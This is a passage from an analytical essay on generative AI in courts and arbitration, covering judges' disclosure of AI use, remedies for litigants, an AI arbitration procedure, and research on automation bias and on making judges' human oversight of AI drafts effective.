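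A duty to disclose would reduce the problem. According to media reports, South Africa's draft policy would require judges to name the tool and describe any material contribution it made to a court document. The judiciary had not finalised the policy by October 2026, but some judges already disclose voluntarily. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, a man whose bank wanted to repossess his Mercedes said the bank had ignored some of his payments. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile his records with the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment, and said she had checked the result. The man lost the car, but he knows which calculation to challenge on appeal. Showing him the reconciliation before the judgment would have been fairer still, because he could have responded to it.

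Disclosure works only if judges are honest, and those who delegate most have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Automatic records of the kind Brazil requires are harder to evade, at least on official systems. But a log can only show the times, for example that a judge opened a draft at 10.02 and signed it at 10.03. This doesn't establish whether the judge reviewed the draft properly, because a minute may be enough in a flight case with no defence.

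### What the losing party can get

An appeal works well if the dispute is about law or documents, because the appeal judges can reach their own conclusion, as Opperman did, and nobody has to prove who wrote the first judgment. The children in Johannesburg were better off with a quick confirmation than with another hearing and more months of uncertainty. But the litigant still gets only one human decision instead of the two the law provides for, and an appeal court may miss the problem, as happened in India.

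An appeal is a poor remedy if the case depends on witnesses. Appeal judges normally defer to the trial judge's view of who was telling the truth, because the trial judge saw the witnesses speak. If software wrote the assessment from a transcript, the appeal judges have no such view to defer to. The right remedy is then annulment and a new hearing before another judge, as the Argentine court ordered. Quebec's Superior Court also required a new arbitrator. The Indian case went back to the same tribunal, which makes a fresh look less likely, especially if the same members hear it.

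The fastest remedy is for a judge to withdraw her own ruling, as happened in New Jersey. She must then decide the case again after already announcing an outcome. This may be harmless if the mistake was limited to two references, but it is unsatisfactory if the software produced the original result, because she now starts from that result.

Discipline does not help the losing party, but it is easier to impose because nobody has to prove that AI made the decision. A judge who cites cases without checking them has not been diligent, whatever tool she used. Opperman considered the errors in FJL v TGO a prima facie case of misconduct and sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates South African lawyers. She chose the Council over the body that disciplines judges because an acting judge remains a practising lawyer after his temporary appointment ends. Not appointing him again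 would have been the simplest response, but it would have left no public finding and no protection for his future clients.

Compensation from the state is the least developed of the remedies. CEPEJ wants states to answer for harm caused by judicial errors and failures of generative AI, and EU law offers a starting point. In *Köbler* (2003), the CJEU held that a state can be liable if a court of last instance manifestly breaches EU law. EU law governs flight compensation, and small claims often allow no appeal, so a passenger who loses €250 because of an invented precedent might qualify. But she would have to show that the breach was manifest and caused her loss, and few people would start a second lawsuit over €250. A cheap way to have a judge reopen the case would help her more than a right to sue the state.

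### Could the parties agree to let AI decide?

In arbitration the parties choose who decides, so they can also choose how much help that person gets. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls drafting an award in 1999, as a trainee lawyer, for the arbitrator he was assisting. The losing company learned of this from the bill and went to court. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to an assistant who would do substantive work, and the arbitrator had directed and revised the draft. But the court added that an assistant may never take over the decision, and that the arbitrator must have exercised his own judgment.

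In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private body that runs arbitrations, introduced an "AI Arbitrator" for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. It works in four steps:

1. The parties send in their arguments and documents, which the AI reviews.
2. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summary for accuracy.
3. The AI drafts an award.
4. A trained human arbitrator reviews the draft and finalises the award.

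The second step is the most valuable because the parties know the file better than anyone and have a strong motive to read closely. In the flight case, an airline that received the summary would immediately see that its weather report was missing, whereas a busy judge might not. But only the human arbitrator can check how the AI then weighs the report in the draft award, and having a finished text in front of her anchors her judgment. Whether she decides the case or merely signs the draft depends on how carefully she works, so the name "AI Arbitrator" may turn out to be accurate, though the procedure does not require it to be.

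Milo believes that fully informed parties can agree to a larger role for AI in their arbitration. The Supreme Court of Appeal's warning about assistants suggests that even informed consent has limits, at least under South African law. The case for consent is still strong between two building companies that negotiated their contract and want a quick decision, because a bad award would harm only them.

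A court could copy the four steps for small claims without relying on consent, as long as a judge really reviews the draft. CEPEJ accepts AI drafts in standardised procedures, and letting the parties correct the summary would make these drafts safer. Consent becomes important if the court wants to skip the judge's review or make it cursory. CEPEJ calls for a ban on fully automated judgments, with no exception for parties who consent, and there are good reasons to be stricter with courts than with arbitrators. A court's judgment carries the authority of the state, and other passengers and airlines, who have not agreed to the procedure, will rely on it as a sign of what the law is.

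Consent is also less free than it looks. An airline could put consent to an AI judgment in the small print of every ticket. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the Strasbourg Court accepted that people can give up their right to an ordinary court in favour of arbitration, but only if they do so freely and unequivocally. It found that a speed skater who had to accept arbitration to compete had not done so freely. A passenger who can choose between an AI judgment this week and a human one in eighteen months has more choice than the skater had, but a state that underfunds its courts could make the human option steadily worse until nobody picks it.

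An acceptable version would probably ask both sides only after the dispute has arisen, tell them plainly what the software does, and let either of them have a judge hear the whole case afresh at no extra cost. The passenger would then keep her right to a judge while agreeing to try a quick answer first. If almost nobody asked for the second hearing, people might be content with the AI's decisions, or they might feel that €250 was not worth filling in another form. The court would have to send a random sample of the cases to judges to find out which.

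## What makes a judge's control effective?

A judge who is free to reject an AI output will not necessarily reject the bad ones, though almost every rule on AI in courts assumes so. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that rely on human oversight, and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these texts expect. Governments buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more. Even people who do not defer to a risk score tend to give risk more weight after seeing one, usually without noticing.

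Green also argues that the human check leads officials and the public to accept tools they would otherwise refuse. In Loomis, for example, the Wisconsin court found COMPAS scores acceptable because judges kept their discretion, and it upheld the sentence because the score had made no real difference. Green answers that a score is useless unless it changes sentences, which is the effect that worried the court. He would improve or stop using a tool that needs frequent overrides.

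Newer evidence on public opinion supports this argument. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 people assess decisions on bail, sentencing and arbitration. People found an algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's, but the difference vanished when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, though among Black liberal participants it only narrowed. The review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, and even minimal scrutiny was enough to produce this effect, according to NJB's announcement of a talk on the study (*Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*). Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a court makes a flawed system look fair by adding a judge who barely checks its recommendations.

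That judge may also take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, except that the human protects the system instead of the person. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which misled them. A judge who signs a draft based only on the passenger's claim is in a similar position, because someone else decided not to show her the airline's weather report.

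### Can people do the checking after all?

Green's pessimism fits the evidence from bail courts, where most judges in one city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But a minority did better, and Green himself cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County who caught many of their tool's errors. His advice to fix or drop a bad tool is sound, but it helps little with a tool that is right 98% of the time. Courts have judges partly because nobody can program in every consideration that might matter in a future case.

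The non-binding rule also protects judges' independence, whether or not they catch errors. This is a good reason to keep the rule, but not to buy the software. Officials make a mistake when they treat a judge's freedom to reject a tool's output as proof that the tool is safe. Green would also keep human oversight, but he wants an agency to justify each tool in writing, show evidence that its staff can oversee it, and win public approval before using it.

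Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that operators have caught automated systems' errors in practice, and they set out what a person needs in order to do so:

- the power to change the outcome
- enough knowledge of the situation
- control over their own actions and attention
- the intention to do the job properly

Most of these conditions match the information, time, skill and freedom that effective control requires. Intention is new, and it is important for courts because a judge whose promotion depends on clearing files has a reason not to look for problems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the same conditions and adds that motivating, satisfying work makes the right intentions more likely. Checking dozens of near-identical drafts a day is not motivating or satisfying work.

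Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible. This suggests an answer to Elish's problem, since a judge who lacked any of the three should not take all the blame. CEPEJ gives the judge exclusive responsibility for the decision, which is fair only if the court has given her the means to exercise it.

### Nine minutes for each draft

A judge who has to approve 40 drafts in a six-hour day has nine minutes for each. The file in a simple flight case might have 20 pages. At a minute and a half per page, she needs 30 minutes to read it, and perhaps ten more to read the draft, check it against the file and correct it. At 40 minutes per case, she can handle nine cases a day, and all 40 would take almost 27 hours. If she spends five of her nine minutes on the draft, she has time to read fewer than three pages of the file and has to guess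 which ones matter.

Figures from Pakistan indicate roughly how long judges spend on a case without AI. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI assistant with 1,559 trial judges there. The judges decided an average of 115 cases a month and spent 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing. That comes to about 70 hours a month, or 37 minutes per decision, not counting hearings. Pakistan's courts are busy, with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. A judge with 40 drafts a day would have a quarter as much time for each one.

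The time a judge needs to review an AI output depends on the type of case. Nine minutes may be enough for an undefended claim with a four-page file. A court should therefore measure how long a careful review takes for each type of case and use that to set the number of cases a judge reviews each day. If it bases the number on the backlog instead, the judge will still be able to disregard an output, as Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires, but she will seldom have time to find out when she should.

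### Forming a view before seeing the output

If the judge has to reach a provisional view first, the output cannot anchor it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this idea in an online experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave correct advice 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before they can accept an answer. The table shows what participants did when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

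| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to think made bad advice less harmful, but people who had never seen that advice did much better. Across all the questions, participants picked the right ingredient about equally often with either kind of AI help (56% and 57%), compared with 42% without AI. The forcing measures therefore didn't make people more accurate overall, presumably because people also rejected some good advice. A court might still want these measures, since an unnoticed wrong judgment is worse than a slow one.

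The measures do not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That task is closer to a judge's work than choosing ingredients. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which such measures made automation bias worse. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the measures that most reduce over-reliance are often those users find frustrating or cumbersome. Judges' satisfaction with a tool is therefore a poor indicator of whether it protects their judgment.

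In *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), CEPEJ's advisory board on AI describes a stricter version of this idea for drafts. The judge first settles the essential points of the decision and enters them in a template. The AI does not respond if she skips this step. Afterwards, someone checks that the draft matches her points. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Judge Rodriguez, of the federal court for western Texas, voluntarily decides first too when he sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows particularly well.

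The final check compares the draft only with what the judge decided. If she overlooked the weather report, the draft will match her points perfectly and still be wrong. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) similarly criticises existing forcing measures because they still explain only the machine's own choice. A judge who leans towards the passenger would learn more from a list of the evidence for and against the airline's storm defence.

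### Showing advice only when it is likely to help

Software could also withhold its advice when the judge is likely to do better alone. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 lay participants. Each participant assessed 50 defendants, first predicting without help the risk that the defendant would violate the terms of release before trial. A second model, trained on people's earlier predictions, then estimated whether the risk tool was likely to be more accurate than the participant, who saw the tool's score only if the model estimated that it was.

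Noti and Chen scored each prediction as one minus its error, so a prediction of 20% risk received 0.8 if the defendant complied and 0.2 if not. The average was 0.560 without advice and 0.578 when participants always saw the tool's score after making their own prediction. With selective advice, which appeared in 37% of cases, the average rose to 0.622. Showing advice at random gave no such gain, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases. Participants also took advice more seriously when it was rarer. When their own prediction differed from the tool's score, they adopted the tool's score exactly 74% of the time with selective advice and 31% of the time when advice always appeared.

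People who saw the tool's score in every case also began to imitate it, even in the predictions they made before seeing it. Participants without advice predicted zero risk 10.5% of the time, and these predictions were more accurate than their average. The tool never predicted zero, and people who saw its score every time almost stopped predicting it too. Having judges decide before they see the score is therefore weaker protection than it looks, because after a few hundred cases the software may have partly shaped their initial view.

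Selective advice has its own drawbacks. Suppose 300 of 1,000 defendants will violate their terms. At the experiment's error rates, selective advice would produce about 106 fewer false alarms than constant advice, but people would wrongly rate about 29 more violators as low-risk. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a court weighs needless detention against a missed danger. The method also needs data on outcomes, which courts rarely have outside bail. Finally, a judge who knows that the software gives advice only when that advice is predicted to improve on her view will take the absence of advice as approval.

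### Drafts on request

Spanish law requires that a draft appear only when the judge asks for it, so she at least chooses when to risk being anchored by it. In the food experiment, showing advice on request worked about as well as the other forcing measures. But those participants could ask without effort, and they had no backlog. A judge with 40 files will probably request a draft for each, so this measure protects her only if she has time to write some judgments without one.

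JudgeGPT, the assistant in the Pakistani trial, also worked on request. It was a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and connected to a library of about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. Mehmood and colleagues randomly gave 1,197 judges access and training in how to use it, 180 access and a general course on technology and law, and 182 only the general course. At a typical level of participation, districts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly. The targeted training raised use fourfold and moved judges towards limited tasks, such as improving or summarising a text, and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to verify.

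This is the best evidence so far that judges can use a language model without an obvious loss of quality. It is weaker evidence about control, because the trial did not test whether judges caught the assistant's mistakes. Litigants cannot appeal against an omission they never notice, and the researchers measured quality by having a GPT model compare judgments that the judges had submitted themselves. Two Pakistani lawyers, taken together, agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. A gain of 6.3% also does not justify a court in expecting its judges to work four times as fast.

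### Checking the sources and giving reasons

JudgeGPT puts its sources in footnotes that a judge can open. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources made people rely less on a language model's wrong answers and more on its correct ones. This is unusual, because most aids either raise or lower reliance on both. The effort needed to check an answer probably explains part of the effect. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less work than solving the task alone. A footnote that links to the exact paragraph of a precedent meets this condition, but one that links to a 90-page judgment may not.

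Links to sources are particularly useful because language models write well even when they are wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which tested that year's models on an exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, the examiners warned that "deceptive fluency" could lead inexperienced lawyers to accept flawed arguments. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are no easier to spot. Links also don't reveal evidence that a draft leaves out. A court could therefore add a list of all the documents in the file that the draft never cites. The judge could check it in about a minute, and in the flight case it would be more useful than all the footnotes because it would include the missing weather report.

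Another safeguard is to require judges to give reasons based on the case rather than the risk score, as the court in Loomis did. Language models weaken this safeguard because they can write detailed, case-specific reasons for a judge who has read nothing. The requirement still helps if the judge writes the decisive reasons herself, or at least notes them before seeing the AI's draft. This takes time in every case, including the many in which the draft was right.

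Judges should not need any special justification to depart from an AI output. Under CEPEJ's rule to this effect, the court loses some information about why judges disagree with its software, but rejecting an output remains as easy as accepting it. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and Green says that researchers still need to evaluate whether this helps. Even without such a study, the case against applying this practice to judges is strong, because a supervisor who must approve an override takes over part of the decision.

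### Logs, audits and a way back

Logs can record what a judge asked the AI, as well as when the judge signed. Mehmood and colleagues used JudgeGPT's chat logs to distinguish judges' requests for information or better wording from requests that handed over more substantive parts of judging. A court could use the same method to check whether its judges have begun asking "who should win?" instead of "is this sentence clear?" The judiciary should hold these logs, as CEPEJ recommends, and the parties should receive a short statement of what the AI did in their case.

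None of these experiments tested whether such disclosure improves decisions, and the fairness study suggests that the public will ask few questions once it hears that a judge was involved. The parties are a better audience for the disclosure because they know the file and the losing side has a reason to question the decision.

Override rates are a poor measure of control, although some guidelines treat constant agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. A more informative audit checks for errors by giving a second judge a random sample of files without the AI drafts. For a court with 10,000 cases a year, a 2% sample is 200 files, which at 40 minutes each would take 133 hours, or about 22 six-hour days. The court would also need some pairs of judges who both work without drafts, because judges disagree even when no software is involved.

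*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) uses the term "structured distrust" for building verification and challenge into every stage of a system's life. Similarly, CEPEJ's advisory board wants courts to introduce drafting tools gradually in pilot courts, publish evaluations before deployment, and keep alternatives to AI available. England's steering group for court AI could insist on such evaluations.

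A pilot is reversible only if the court could still cope without the tool. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saves about $38.50 for every dollar spent, based on the salaries of the extra judges who would otherwise do the work. In Pakistan, which has far too few judges, the saving means shorter delays. A richer country might instead save money by leaving judicial posts empty. The court could then not switch off the software, even if the evaluation went badly. Keeping enough judges to return to working without the tool is expensive, and is probably the cost governments will be least willing to pay.

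### Signs that control has become merely formal

Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Courts can look for less obvious versions of the same problem. Each sign in the table may have an innocent explanation, so a single sign should lead to an inquiry rather than a conclusion about the judges.

| Sign | Where a court could see it | Possible innocent explanation |
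|---|---|---|
| A judge's correction has no effect | Corrected drafts that go out in their original form | A technical fault that staff fix quickly |
| Judges sign before they could have read the file | Times at which they open documents and sign | Very short files, or judges who read on paper |
| Deliberate errors survive review | Test files with mistakes planted in the drafts | Judges without drafts make as many mistakes |
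| Judges' first views drift towards the software's | Views they record before seeing the output | They have learned from it, and later outcomes prove them right |
| Judges make fewer changes when they are busier | Edits per draft in busy and quiet weeks | Busy weeks bring simpler cases |
| Work stops when the software fails | What judges do during an outage | The outage also blocks access to the files |

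Another sign of whether a judge's control is effective is how the court responds to an error. Green recounts how police in Detroit arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", not facial recognition, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A court does much the same if it praises its software for accuracy and then disciplines the judge who signed a bad draft. If it punishes her but leaves the software, the screen and the 40 drafts a day unchanged, it was probably using her review to shift blame onto her rather than to catch errors.
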